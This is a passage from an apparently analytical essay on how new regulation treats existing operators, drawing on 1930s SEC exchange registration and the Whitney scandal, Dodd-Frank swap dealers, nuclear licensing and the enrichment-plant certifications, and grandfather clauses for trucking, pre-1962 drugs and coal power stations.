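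On 1 October 1934, temporary registration took effect for 2,910 issues of stock, with more than two billion shares, and 1,968 issues of bonds, with a face value of nearly $29 billion. Trading in them could continue as before. The SEC created a provisional registration for securities that missed that date, and about a hundred used it. Provisional registration ended ninety days after the SEC published the form for permanent registration.

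The SEC then had nine months to design the permanent system. It needed a form for each kind of issuer, because a railway in bankruptcy or a foreign government could not answer the same questions as a manufacturer. After consulting companies, accountants and exchanges, it approved Form 10, which suited most corporations, on 20 December. Eight more forms followed before July, but a few came too late for companies to use in time.

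The SEC decided that every issuer should have at least ninety days after the right form appeared, and used its power to grant exemptions to cover those still waiting. It also gave all listed securities an extra fifteen days, until 16 July, so that exchanges would have an accurate list of what they could trade.

When trading opened on 16 July 1935, 3,345 securities from 1,841 issuers had permanent registration. Another 1,048 securities from 601 issuers were still temporarily exempt or provisionally registered. About three-quarters of the securities had therefore moved to permanent registration on time, but the rest included more than $10 billion of bonds. The combined total was nearly 500 below the number given temporary registration in October 1934. Removals from the exchanges may explain part of the gap, since the SEC had dealt with 95 applications to withdraw or strike securities by the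 end of June.

Permanent status came before the SEC had studied the filings closely. Staff had time before 16 July only to look for obvious errors and omissions, and did the detailed work afterwards. By November 1935 companies had also made 529 requests to keep parts of their filings confidential, and the SEC had held 124 hearings on them.

Exchanges traded some securities that the issuing company had not listed there. These securities needed different treatment because a company with no listing to protect might see no reason to file. Congress allowed an exchange to keep trading them until June 1936 if it had admitted them before 1 March 1934. Until July 1935, exchanges could also take up securities that another registered exchange had listed on 1 March 1934. The SEC received 2,808 applications under these two provisions and refused only 32. It received about a hundred objections, mostly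 from companies.

### Dealers outside the exchanges

Much of the securities business took place "over the counter", meaning directly between dealers and customers without an exchange. In section 15, Congress gave the SEC power to create a registration scheme for these dealers rather than writing one itself. The scheme was meant to protect investors about as well as they were protected on an exchange.

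The SEC first studied existing state laws for licensing brokers and dealers. It published its own registration rules on 6 May 1935. They were to take effect on 1 January 1936, fifteen months after the ban on unregistered exchanges did. The SEC had received 3,488 applications by the end of June and 5,080 by November. Staff checked whether the people running each firm had a conviction or a court order against them for securities offences, and expected to hold many hearings on whether to refuse registration.

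It was sensible to bring in the exchanges first because there were about forty of them and each could be made responsible for its members, whereas the SEC had to deal with thousands of over-the-counter dealers one at a time. But as a result, for more than a year a dealer barred from an exchange could do business off it without registering with the SEC.

### Making the exchanges enforce the law

The arrangement with the exchanges saved the SEC much work. An exchange already had committees to hear complaints, and it could punish unethical conduct that broke no statute or end a member's career by expelling him. If an exchange failed to enforce the Act, the SEC could suspend its registration for up to a year or withdraw it.

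That threat was hard to believe against the New York Stock Exchange, however. Most of the country's trading took place there, so closing it would have punished the whole market for the faults of the exchange's managers. The SEC also had smaller powers, such as suspending or expelling individual members itself. It could also order an exchange to change its rules on certain subjects, such as commission rates and members' finances, if the exchange had refused a written request to do so.

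At first the SEC mostly made requests. It studied how members traded for their own benefit, wrote model rules to limit the abuses, and in December 1934 prepared to send a draft to the exchanges for criticism. The rules covered practices such as short selling, which is selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. By the end of June 1935, 16 exchanges had adopted them, some in modified form. The SEC called the rules experimental and checked how they worked using about 380 reports a week from exchanges and their members.

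Reform of how the exchanges governed themselves met more resistance. In January 1935 the SEC reported that brokers who served the public held 52% of the seats on the New York Stock Exchange but only a third of those on its governing committee. Members who traded mainly among themselves controlled the exchange. The SEC made eleven recommendations, none of them compulsory.

Richard Whitney, the exchange's president, had told the drafters of the 1934 Act that "the exchange is a perfect institution", according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*. He rejected all eleven points and denied that the SEC had any right to interfere. He backed down when several leading brokers, who hoped that regulation would bring back customers, publicly sided with the SEC. The exchange adopted the recommendations at least in part, and the next month Whitney lost the presidency to Charles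 Gay, one of those brokers.

The change was superficial. Whitney's allies kept control of the board, and Time described their method as agreeing to any reform and then evading it on a technicality. William O. Douglas, who became chairman of the SEC in September 1937, told the exchange to reform itself or be taken over.

### The Whitney scandal

On 8 March 1938 the exchange suspended Whitney's brokerage firm for insolvency. He pleaded guilty to grand larceny and went to Sing Sing prison with a sentence of five to ten years.

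The SEC's *Report on Investigation* (1938) found that Richard Whitney had first misused a customer's securities in 1926 and had done so regularly from 1930. His firm had been insolvent for at least three and a half years, which means it was insolvent by September 1934 at the latest, the month in which exchanges began to apply for registration. The New York Stock Exchange's most prominent member had therefore been running an insolvent firm for the whole time that the Act had required the exchange to police its members. The exchange took no disciplinary action until March 1938.

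The exchange is harder to excuse because some people knew of Whitney's trouble. In November 1937 he could not return securities that belonged to the exchange's Gratuity Fund, which supported the families of dead members. His brother George, a partner in the bank J. P. Morgan & Co., lent him $1,082,000 to put this right. George Whitney testified, according to Time, that he had borrowed the money from another partner, Thomas Lamont, and had told him in general terms about the trouble. The SEC did not hear of it until the evening of 7 March 1938, more than three months later.

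The SEC blamed an unwritten "code of silence", in the words of a cable in the Timaru Herald's *Strong Criticism* (1938). In a reply printed in Time's *Code of Silence*, J. P. Morgan said nothing had been concealed from the exchange, because the exchange's vice president, who chaired the fund, had himself demanded the securities and got them back. If the reply is accurate, it helps the bank but hurts the exchange, since it means a senior officer of the exchange knew that Whitney had failed to hand over property in his care.

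In November 1938 the SEC sent the exchange its evidence about other members, with a covering letter saying that the exchange should decide whether anyone had broken its rules (SEC, 1938). The exchange decided to do nothing. In a draft statement, the SEC (1938) concluded that the right balance between exchanges and government would not exist "until rules are applied to the little fellow and the big shot alike".

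The SEC was also partly to blame. Since October 1934 it had been able to limit a broker's debts in proportion to his capital and restrict how he used customers' securities, but it was still studying both subjects in 1935 and still only proposing rules in its 1938 report on Whitney. It could also have examined his firm's books at any time. In an earlier draft of that report, the SEC (1938) described its chosen part in the exchanges' internal regulation as a "residual role". It also said that exchange members had an exceptionally good record on financial failures, so Whitney's case was not typical of brokers.

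The three months of silence are stronger evidence against the system than the theft, because they suggest that incumbents are poor at reporting one another when the offender is powerful and the harm is still private. A government inspector might have missed the theft too, so one embezzler does not prove that incumbents should never enforce a law.

The scandal led to reforms that requests had not. Within hours of expelling Whitney, the exchange adopted a new constitution with a smaller board, a professional staff and a full-time paid president. Later in 1938 it proposed annual independent audits for firms dealing with the public, surprise inspections and a limit on debts of fifteen times working capital. The SEC kept the system of enforcement by exchanges and usually let them take the lead until 1975, when Congress increased the SEC's powers over them.

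### Swap dealers after 2010

Congress used a similar approach after the 2008 financial crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required swap dealers, most of them large banks already in the business, to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate or an oil price.

The CFTC's *Registration of Swap Dealers and Major Swap Participants* (2012) set out the registration process and required every dealer to join a registered self-regulatory body. The CFTC delegated the registration work to one such body, the National Futures Association, which could notify applicants that they were provisionally registered and later confirm that they complied with the rules.

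Many of those rules did not exist yet. The law firm Davis Polk warned that dealers would have to register provisionally without knowing what permanent registration would require. The stock exchanges had likewise agreed in 1934 to requirements they did not yet know. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a provisional dealer that cannot show that it meets a requirement must withdraw its application and stop entering into new swaps, but the text does not require it to cancel its existing swaps.

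The first swap dealers became provisionally registered around the end of 2012. WilmerHale's *Update on NFA's Swap Dealer Examinations and Upcoming Priorities* (2016), a law firm's client alert, reported nearly four years later that the two regulators thought firms had been given enough time to implement the rules fully. The provisional period therefore appears to have lasted at least about four years, and the 2024 regulations still provided for the status. By comparison, temporary registration for listed securities lasted nine months in 1934 and 1935, with short extensions for some.

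The difference is partly due to swap rules being more complicated than company disclosure forms. The end date probably mattered too. In 1934 Congress set a date on which trading in an unregistered security would become illegal, and the SEC worked under what it called "heavy pressure of time" to have its forms ready. Swap dealers kept their provisional status until they could show compliance, so delays in writing or applying the rules prolonged it.

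## Exempting existing operators: nuclear energy after 1954

Congress had no private reactor industry to license in 1954 because the first Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1946, had given the government a monopoly on fissile material and the plants that produced and used it. In *Controlling the Atom*, a history of early nuclear regulation, Mazuzan and Walker (1984) find it ironic that some of the most conservative politicians in Congress championed this monopoly after spending their careers fighting big government. They attribute its wide acceptance to the legacy of the wartime bomb project and the start of the Cold War.

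The nuclear operators of 1954 were the contractors that ran the government's plants for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC); the hospitals, laboratories and factories that used radioactive isotopes; and the owners of a few research reactors. Congress brought the isotope users and reactor owners under a licensing system designed mostly for newcomers.

### Who needed a licence

Section 110 of the 1954 Act exempted contractors from licensing when they processed fissile material, or built or ran a facility, "under contract with and for the account of the Commission". The exemption covered the work rather than the company, so a contractor that wanted its own power station had to apply for a licence. The U.S. Congress set no end date for the exemption.

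The exemption made sense while the AEC owned the plants. The AEC could give contractors orders through their contracts, and its Inspection Division had to check on contractors as well as licence holders. If the plants had needed licences, the AEC would have been deciding whether to approve its own operations. But without licensing decisions, outsiders whose interests might be affected could not demand a hearing and then go to court, as they could when a licence was required.

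| Section | Activity | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | Using isotopes | General or individual licence, with exemptions for low-risk uses |
| 103 | Commercial reactors | Licence for up to 40 years, once the AEC had found that the type had practical value |
| 104a | Reactors for medical treatment | Licence with the minimum of regulation |
| 104b | Reactors built to demonstrate practical value | Licence with the minimum of regulation, on terms compatible with a later commercial licence |
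| 104c | Other research reactors | Licence with the minimum of regulation |
| 110 | Work under contract for the AEC | No licence |

Existing isotope users came under section 81, which banned anyone from possessing the radioactive by-products of reactors without authority. Section 101 did the same for reactors, and neither section contained a grace period. A university that already had a reactor needed a research licence under section 104c, unless it ran the reactor under contract for the AEC.

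However, Congress gave the AEC ways to make the change easy. It could issue a general licence, which covers everyone who meets its terms, or exempt whole classes of isotopes and users if the risk was reasonable. The AEC was also the main source of isotopes, and the government owned all the reactor fuel, so the AEC did not have to search for existing operators as the radio commissioners had. Its power to recall isotopes from users who ignored its safety standards gave it unusually strong control over these small operators.

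### Power stations licensed as research

The AEC could not issue commercial licences without a finding of practical value, so it licensed the early power reactors as research and development under section 104b. By 1961 it had granted provisional construction permits for nine of them.

This was a reasonable description of the first few reactors, since nobody knew whether they would work well or make money. But research licences also carried lighter duties. For commercial licences, the AEC had to seek the Attorney General's advice on competition before issuing one, and had to prefer public and cooperative bodies when applicants competed for a limited number. Congress applied neither requirement to research licences.

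In December 1970 Congress dropped the requirement for a finding of practical value and put new commercial reactors under section 103. Reactors that already had a permit or licence under section 104b stayed there, so a power station's category now depended on a cut-off date. Some large stations ran for decades under a provision Congress had written for experiments. A legislature that gives research a lighter licence should therefore decide in advance when a project stops being research, because the regulator may have little reason to do so.

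### The Fermi reactor

Congress split reactor licensing into two steps. The applicant first got a construction permit, much like the one for radio stations in the 1927 Act, and then applied for a licence to operate what it had built. Unlike the radio commissioners, the AEC also had to find that the plant would operate in line with the 1954 Act and the safety rules before it granted that licence.

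The two steps let a developer start before it has solved every technical problem, but the developer has already spent most of the money by the time the regulator makes the final decision. This worried opponents of the Fermi reactor, which the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC) wanted to build on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The reactor was a fast breeder, designed to produce about 1.2 times as much fissile material as it consumed.

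PRDC applied in January 1956. The AEC's safety advisers were "at best noncommittal", but in August the AEC granted a provisional permit without a public hearing, as the law then allowed. Three trade unions objected, and the AEC held hearings through much of 1957. It confirmed the permit in May 1959, finding "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of this general type could run at the site without undue risk. It admitted that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material, but it expected research to answer that question before the reactor started up.

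In 1960 an appeals court set the permit aside because it thought the AEC had to be as sure of safety before construction as before operation. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, reasoned that reactor technology was changing quickly and that builders might solve a problem during construction that had seemed insoluble. The congressional committee that oversaw the AEC had also known about the procedure for years and had never suggested changing it.

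The unions argued that the Atomic Energy Commission could not be trusted to ignore the Power Reactor Development Company's enormous investment when it decided on the operating licence. The government and the company conceded that the commission had no authority to consider the investment. The Court relied on this concession, so it did not have to settle the point. Brennan wrote that the company had gone ahead "with its eyes open" and might never get a licence.

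In 1954, power companies told Congress that it was unfair to let a company spend large sums on a reactor and then refuse permission to run it, and that the risk would discourage investment. Congress did not change the bill, and it also rejected the amendment the industry requested in 1955.

Justice Douglas, who dissented with Justice Black, thought a company's investment would influence the agency whatever the law said. Once the company had invested millions, the momentum would be on its side, and "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same fear when the Senate debated the bill.

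Brennan was answering a legal question, but Douglas's concern was how officials would act in practice. Officials forbidden to consider the money invested can still let it affect whether they judge the evidence of safety good enough, and a court would find this hard to detect. The majority pointed to other safeguards: the safety advisers had to publish a report, the unions could have a hearing and go to court again, and the reactor could reach full power only in stages, with a public hearing at each. These safeguards would not remove the financial pressure, but they would force the AEC to give reasons in public.

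The AEC licensed the reactor to operate in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. The accident caused no dangerous release outside the plant. It is not evidence either way on whether the money already spent had swayed the AEC.

Unlike an incumbent, PRDC knew before it started building that it would need an operating licence. A firm already operating when a licensing law passes had no such warning when it did its earlier spending. The argument that the firm took the risk knowingly is therefore much stronger for money spent after the law was passed, or at least seriously proposed.

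### New rules for licensed reactors

A reactor can run for forty years or more, so its regulator will learn things after issuing the licence. Section 187 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes the terms of every licence subject to change when Congress amends the Act or the regulator issues new rules. A licence holder therefore has no right to keep operating under the rules that applied when it built the plant.

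The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's licensing work in 1975, limits its own use of this power. Its backfit rule, section 50.109 of its regulations, restricts changes to a plant's equipment, design or procedures that result from a new rule or a new staff interpretation of an old one. To impose such a change, the NRC must normally find that it would substantially increase the overall protection of the public or of national security, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs, including lost output while the plant is shut for the work.

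There are three exceptions to the cost test. The NRC can order a change without it:

- to make a plant comply with its licence, with existing rules or with its owner's written commitments;
- to ensure adequate protection of the public;
- to define or redefine what level of protection is adequate.

The last two exceptions matter most, because they stop an owner from arguing that basic safety is too expensive. A federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule in 1987 because its wording might have let the NRC consider cost even when deciding what adequate protection required. The NRC issued a corrected version in 1988, and the same court upheld it the next year.

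The rule spares owners from having to keep rebuilding a plant to suit the latest ideas of the regulator's staff, which would prevent them from planning and could make the plant harder to run safely. But the test also favours old plants. Suppose that a modification costs $10 million and prevents an average of $1 million of harm a year. If we ignore interest, it is worth making at a plant with twenty years left to run but not at one with five. The test also shields a plant from more changes if its design makes them expensive. Over time, the rule can leave the oldest designs furthest behind current standards, although never below the level of safety the NRC considers adequate.

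### Converting the enrichment plants

The contractors' exemption lasted more than forty years at two uranium enrichment plants, in Paducah, Kentucky, and Portsmouth, Ohio. Both used gaseous diffusion, which raises the proportion of uranium-235 in uranium hexafluoride gas until the material can fuel a reactor. When Congress split up the AEC in the 1970s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) got the power to license private facilities, and the plants eventually passed to the Department of Energy. According to the NRC's *NRC Issues Regulations for Enrichment Plants in Ohio, Kentucky* (1994), the NRC did not regulate the plants because a contractor still ran them.

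Congress ended this arrangement with the Energy Policy Act of 1992. The act created the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), a government company, to lease and run the plants, and ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set safety standards for them within two years. This was the closest American nuclear law came to bringing a working industry under new regulation. USEC's president, William Timbers, said at the NRC's *Briefing on Certification of USEC* (1996) that these facilities were the first to come under NRC regulation while already operating.

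| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 October 1992 | The Energy Policy Act became law |
| 1 July 1993 | USEC began running the plants |
| September 1994 | The NRC issued its standards |
| April 1995 | USEC applied, and NRC staff rejected the applications the next month |
| 15 September 1995 | USEC submitted revised applications |
| 7 November 1995 | USEC submitted the compliance plans |
| 16 September 1996 | NRC staff decided in favour of certification |
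| 26 November 1996 | The NRC issued the certificates |
| 3 March 1997 | The NRC took over regulation of the plants |

USEC needed a certificate of compliance instead of a licence. The NRC had recognised in its proposed rules that the plants were designed long before the new standards existed (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1994), and a simple pass-or-fail test would probably have closed both. The U.S. Congress therefore let a plant qualify either by meeting the standards or by getting the NRC to approve a plan for meeting them. Congress limited this concession to the old technology, so USEC would need an ordinary licence for a plant that used another method, such as lasers.

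A compliance plan had to list each requirement that the plant did not yet meet and explain how and when the plant would meet it. It also had to justify running the plant in the meantime and describe any extra precautions. The Department of Energy wrote the plans because it owned the plants and was responsible for conditions that existed before USEC arrived. USEC then submitted the plans to the NRC. This arrangement caused friction at first because USEC attached a list of its objections to the plans.

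The Department went on regulating the plants until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was ready, so they did not have to shut down and always had a regulator, but nothing forced anyone to hurry. In September 1994 the NRC expected to take over in late 1995. The first applications were so poor that its staff refused to review them, and the handover came more than a year late. The NRC used part of the delay to place inspectors at both plants and train them.

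*Status of Certification of the U.S. Enrichment Corporation's Gaseous Diffusion Plants* (Taylor, 1996), a paper by the NRC's most senior staff official, describes what the staff found in the meantime. The clearest example concerned the autoclaves, the steam-heated vessels in which workers warmed cylinders of uranium hexafluoride. If a cylinder leaked, the autoclave was supposed to contain the gas. The two plants had 35 autoclaves, and nobody had tested any of them at accident pressure since installation. USEC began such tests in 1996, but the NRC's staff thought the tests were inadequate because they left out some important valves. In the final plan, USEC agreed to modify the autoclaves so that it could test them properly.

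In 1995 the Department of Energy had found that parts of the Paducah plant's structure might be too weak to withstand the earthquake it was supposed to survive. Strengthening them would take longer than certification. Taylor put the work in the compliance plan and required USEC, until the work was finished, to maintain temporary precautions and document why it was safe to keep operating.

Some faults concerned control of the uranium. USEC had asked for a certificate limited to 10% enrichment, which spared it the stricter security rules for more highly enriched material. But Portsmouth had recently produced small amounts of uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% by accident. The Department had also stored contaminated waste and old equipment in buildings that USEC now leased, and in some cases nobody knew how much uranium they contained. USEC's first quality assurance programme did not adequately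 cover some systems for containing gas, fighting fires and preventing an accidental chain reaction.

Timbers told the commissioners that the plants had run safely for forty years. Even if that was true, the record could not show whether equipment needed only in an accident would work. An existing operator's history is useful evidence about its routine operation, but a regulator has to test its emergency systems separately.

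The new system was not stricter in every way. By August 1996 the staff had agreed on a set of binding technical requirements about half as long as the Department's old list. Some of the old requirements had protected the government's investment rather than safety, and others became part of the plants' ordinary procedures.

The NRC was willing to certify the plants before it had a satisfactory analysis of how they might fail, which was a large part of the safety case. The Department had been trying since 1985 to correct errors in each plant's safety analysis, and it did not expect to finish until February 1997. The NRC made this a compliance plan item too. USEC would have six months after the Department finished to submit the new analyses and propose how to deal with any problems they revealed.

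That was a real concession, but the staff limited it. The rules for the plants contained their own version of the backfit rule, but Taylor said the staff did not plan to apply it to the new analyses or related safety findings, because these were part of achieving compliance for the first time. Protecting an existing operator from new requirements is easier to justify once it has met the original ones. If the backfit rule had applied, USEC could have demanded a cost-benefit study before fixing faults the plants already had.

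Companies in the Lockheed Martin group were running the plants for USEC and also preparing the safety analyses for the Department. The NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, asked whether the companies were separate enough to avoid a conflict of interest. A USEC executive replied that they negotiated with each other as toughly as competitors. When few people outside an industry understand its equipment, a regulator may have to rely on the incumbents' experts, which is a good reason to start training its own staff early.

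The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) announced in *NRC Issues Initial Certification Decision for Uranium Enrichment Plants* (1996) that the first certificates would last until the end of 1998. Congress had originally required annual certification, but in 1996 it allowed intervals of up to five years. The NRC renewed both certificates in 2003 (*NRC Recertifies Two Gaseous Diffusion Plants Operated by United States Enrichment Corporation*, 2003) and again in 2008 (NRC, 2008). The plants thus stayed in their special category long after the transition, but they had to reapply regularly.

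The case is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually favourable. There were only two plants, and the government owned them both. USEC was a government company until it was privatised in 1998, and the Department of Energy was responsible for the cost of old faults. A private incumbent would have had to pay for the repairs itself, giving it much more reason to resist the compliance plan.

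## Grandfather clauses and what they cost

Congress let the enrichment plants keep running on condition that they eventually meet the new standards. A grandfather clause waives some or all of that condition. These clauses take four main forms, which differ mostly in how the exemption ends.

| Form | Example | What ends the privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent exemption | Houses built too close to a road | Nothing, while the house stands unaltered |
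| Exemption until modification | Coal power stations under the Clean Air Act of 1970 | A major change that increases pollution |
| Licence on proof of earlier operation | Truck and bus companies under the Motor Carrier Act of 1935 | Nothing, since the operator now has an ordinary licence |
| Exemption with an end date | Drugs approved before 1962 | A date in the law, then a ruling on each drug |

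### Houses too close to the road

A town that requires houses to stand at least 50 feet from the road will usually let an existing house that is 30 feet away stay there permanently. *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell, 2007) uses this example in an economic analysis of when the law should exempt people who acted under older rules. Moving the house would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and the benefit would be mostly aesthetic. Neither the cost nor the benefit is likely to change much, so the exemption needs no end date.

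Local governments are stricter when safety is at stake and compliance is cheap. American courts have upheld orders that made existing owners give up their septic tanks and pay to join a sewer. Many towns also end an exemption if the owner spends more than a set share of the building's value, often 50%, on alterations. This makes sense because electricians already opening the walls can bring old wiring up to standard at little extra cost.

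### Truck companies and the proof of past operation

Congress began to license interstate trucking and bus services on 9 August 1935. A newcomer had to persuade the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which already regulated the railways, that the public needed its service. A company that had genuinely been operating on 1 June 1935, and had continued since, could get a certificate for the same routes or territory without that proof. It could lawfully keep operating while it waited for a decision.

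The cut-off date fell ten weeks before the Act became law, so nobody could qualify by buying a truck after it passed. Companies also had to file their claims by a deadline. The court in *Grove v. United States* explained that without a deadline, the ICC might approve a newcomer to fill a gap in service and then discover an older company with an automatic right to the same traffic. That would create the surplus of carriers that Congress had wanted to prevent.

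The test was less mechanical than it looks, because the ICC had to establish what each company had carried, where, and for whom. The Gregg company ran its own vehicles only in and around Cleveland and used drivers who owned their trucks for everything else. Rosenblum Truck Lines did the opposite, using its own trucks to carry overflow freight for other carriers, which had found the customers. If the ICC had licensed both the company with the trucks and the company with the customers, it would have granted two rights for the same business.

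Such questions took years to settle. Gregg filed its claim in February 1936, and the ICC refused it. When the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1942, the company complained that the delay had deprived it of an advantage, but the Court thought the delay reasonable given the size of the ICC's task. Another claim from the same month was still before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia nine years later, in *Peninsula Corporation v. United States* (1945). Judge McColloch, dissenting in *Johnson v. United States*, objected that the ICC had ruled more than five years after the cut-off date and had based its ruling on four months in 1937.

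Winning a grandfather claim did not always settle what the company was allowed to do. In *Crescent Express Lines, Inc. v. United States* (1943), the Interstate Commerce Commission had issued a narrower certificate than its earlier order had led the company to expect. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this did not deprive the company of any procedural right.

Companies that went to court presumably had harder cases than most, so nine years was not typical. But the cases do show that even an automatic right can be slow to administer when the facts behind it are hard to establish. It was easy to tell whether a radio station was on the air in 1927, while proving a trucking company's past business meant going through old invoices and resolving disputes over routes.

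The clause also left a lasting difference between incumbents, who received their rights because of what they had done before June 1935, and every later applicant, who had to show a public need. In the year to June 1966, motor carrier applications still accounted for 6,767 of the 8,886 formal proceedings that the ICC closed.

### Drugs approved before anyone had to show they worked

From 1938, American drug makers had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. In 1962, Congress required them to show that it was also effective. According to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, the agency also had to evaluate the drugs it had approved for safety alone between 1938 and 1962. Congress gave the makers of those drugs two years before the FDA could withdraw a drug for lack of evidence that it worked.

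The FDA did not have the resources for the job. Camargo's *What are DESI Drugs?*, a consultancy's guide, explains that the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences in 1966 to organise the work. Teams of reviewers read the existing evidence and classed each drug as effective, ineffective or in need of more study. In 1968, four years after the grace period had ended, the FDA set up a programme to act on their findings. The drugs stayed on sale in the meantime, along with many close copies.

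The review covered about 3,400 products sold for more than 16,000 medical uses. The FDA gave these figures to a congressional committee, and FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* reprints them. By 1984 the FDA had found about 2,225 of the products effective for at least one use. For the remaining 1,175 or so, about a third of the total, it had either found no effective use or not reached a final decision. Most of these had been on sale for more than twenty years.

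In a 1984 scandal, an injectable vitamin E product called E-Ferol was linked to the deaths of premature infants, and a congressman asked the FDA what other drugs were on sale without approval. The FDA's answer ran to 1,524 pages. It included an estimated 1,800 products still under the efficacy review, according to Citeline's *FDA's LIST OF DRUGS MARKETED WITHOUT APPROVED NDAs*. A few of the proceedings were still open in August 2022, sixty years after Congress changed the law.

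The two-year deadline had little effect because, unlike the 1935 deadline for listed securities, it had no automatic consequence. After the deadline passed in 1964, an unproven drug stayed on sale until the FDA acted against it, and its maker gained from every delay.

But an automatic ban would have been worse. About two-thirds of the products turned out to work for something, so a ban in 1964 would have deprived patients of more than 2,000 useful medicines because the government was slow. The FDA could have reduced the harm by ranking the drugs and setting a separate deadline for each group, starting with those that had the weakest evidence or the most dangerous side effects.

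Congress used a similar exemption for medical devices in 1976. The riskiest types already on sale could stay on the market until the FDA called for proof of safety and effectiveness. Newcomers could also use the easier route if their device was "substantially equivalent" to an old one. Including newcomers gave incumbents less protection from competition, but it extended the old standard to new products.

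### Coal power stations

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new power stations, but not existing ones, to meet federal limits on several of the most harmful pollutants. States could still regulate the existing plants. According to *What's Old Is New* (Hsu 2006), people defended the exemption at the time by arguing that a democratic government should not change the rules in the middle of the game, and that a builder can install pollution controls much more cheaply than the owner of a finished plant.

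An old plant lost its exemption if its owner made a major modification that significantly increased its emissions. Routine maintenance did not count as a major modification. The distinction was worth so much money that owners and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fought over it in court for decades. An EPA rule would have treated replacement work as routine if it cost no more than 20% of a set benchmark, but a court threw it out in 2006.

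Shavell's main criticism is that the EPA's test measures the wrong thing. A shutdown for rebuilding may be the cheapest time to fit pollution controls, even if the rebuilt plant will emit no more than before. Under the test, an owner could often rebuild in this way and keep the exemption. A better test would depend on whether the work had made compliance cheap.

The exemption also gave owners a reason to keep old plants open. *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (Nash and Revesz, 2007) argues that owners will run an exempt plant longer than they would with no regulation at all, because any replacement has to meet the expensive new standard. The effect is stronger if they can modernise the old plant without losing the exemption. But if even small modifications end the exemption, some owners will put off useful repairs to keep it.

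The best evidence that this happened comes from *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), which studied sulphur dioxide rules using a new record of what each state required. It found that the exemption cut a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours (48 days) a year.

Those figures imply that about 4% of the boilers would have retired each year without the exemption, compared with 1.6% with it. If both rates stayed constant, 44 of every 100 boilers would still be running after twenty years without the exemption, and 72 with it. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues estimate that the extra pollution did up to $2.5 billion of damage a year, and they describe the calculation as conservative but rough. The retirement estimate is more reliable than the damage estimate, which also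 depends on the value placed on people's health.

Exemptions do not always lead owners to keep old equipment longer. In American commercial printing and paint manufacturing, the age of equipment did not differ significantly between states with and without such exemptions. Power stations may be unusually prone to this effect because they are expensive to replace and an owner can renew one part at a time.

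Congress later had chances to set an end date. *Billboards and Big Utilities* (Varadarajan 2003) describes two Senate bills from October 1998 that would have made the old plants meet the standards for new ones. One of the bills set a ten-year deadline. Neither passed. By then the exemption was 28 years old, and the owners had good reason to defend it. An end date would probably have been easier to win in 1970, when the owners were getting something in return.

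### When an exemption saves money

Shavell's theory starts from a firm that has already installed a safety device. Suppose the device leaves a 7% risk of an accident that would do $700,000 of harm. A better device costs $20,000 and would reduce the risk to 5%. If the firm keeps the old device, the expected harm is 7% of $700,000, or $49,000. If it switches, the expected harm falls to $35,000 but the firm spends $20,000, for a total of $55,000. The firm should therefore keep the old device, even though a new firm with no device should buy the better one.

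In general, an exemption is worthwhile if

*c* > (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *h*

where *c* is the cost of the new precaution, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the risks with the old precaution and the new one, and *h* is the harm that an accident would do. The cost of stopping work to fit the new device strengthens the case for exemption. Savings on maintaining the old device, or money from selling it, weaken the case. If the harm is large enough, the firm should switch anyway.

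The argument applies only to precautions that last. A firm that inspects its tanks for leaks once a week can start inspecting them three times a week at the same cost as a newcomer, so it has no claim to an exemption. The argument is also weak if the incumbent has taken no precautions, because the new rule then brings its full benefit. In that case the only ground for exemption is that precautions are harder to add to an existing plant than to build into a new one.

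Suppose a safety measure prevents harm worth 25 at any plant, but costs 10 to build into a new plant and 40 to add to an old one.

| | New plant | Old plant |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 25 | 25 |
| Cost of compliance | 10 | 40 |
| Net gain | 15 | −15 |

The legislature should apply the rule to new plants and exempt old ones. If there are ten old plants, exempting them saves 150 compared with making them all comply.

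This assumes that the number of old plants is fixed. If the legislature instead announces a cut-off date a year ahead, a company that was going to build after that date can save 10 by finishing sooner. The public then suffers harm worth 25 that the new rule would have prevented, so society is 15 worse off. If ten companies do this, the loss is 150 and the whole saving is gone.

Companies may also spend more to finish early. If each spends an extra 4, each rushed plant costs society 19, and eight of them are enough to wipe out the saving. The legislature cannot easily undo the mistake, because the rushed plants are now old plants and would cost 40 each to refit.

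The example also assumes that the exemption doesn't change when a plant closes. Suppose the harm of 25 is 2.5 a year over the ten years the plant has left. If the exemption leads its owner to run it for twenty years instead, the harm doubles to 50, and refitting it for 40 would have been better. The coal evidence suggests this is a realistic danger.

### Should firms expect any relief?

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argues more broadly against protecting incumbents. He thinks the risk of a new law is much like any other business risk. Governments do not usually compensate a firm when customers lose interest in its product, and firms can insure against losses or spread them among many shareholders.

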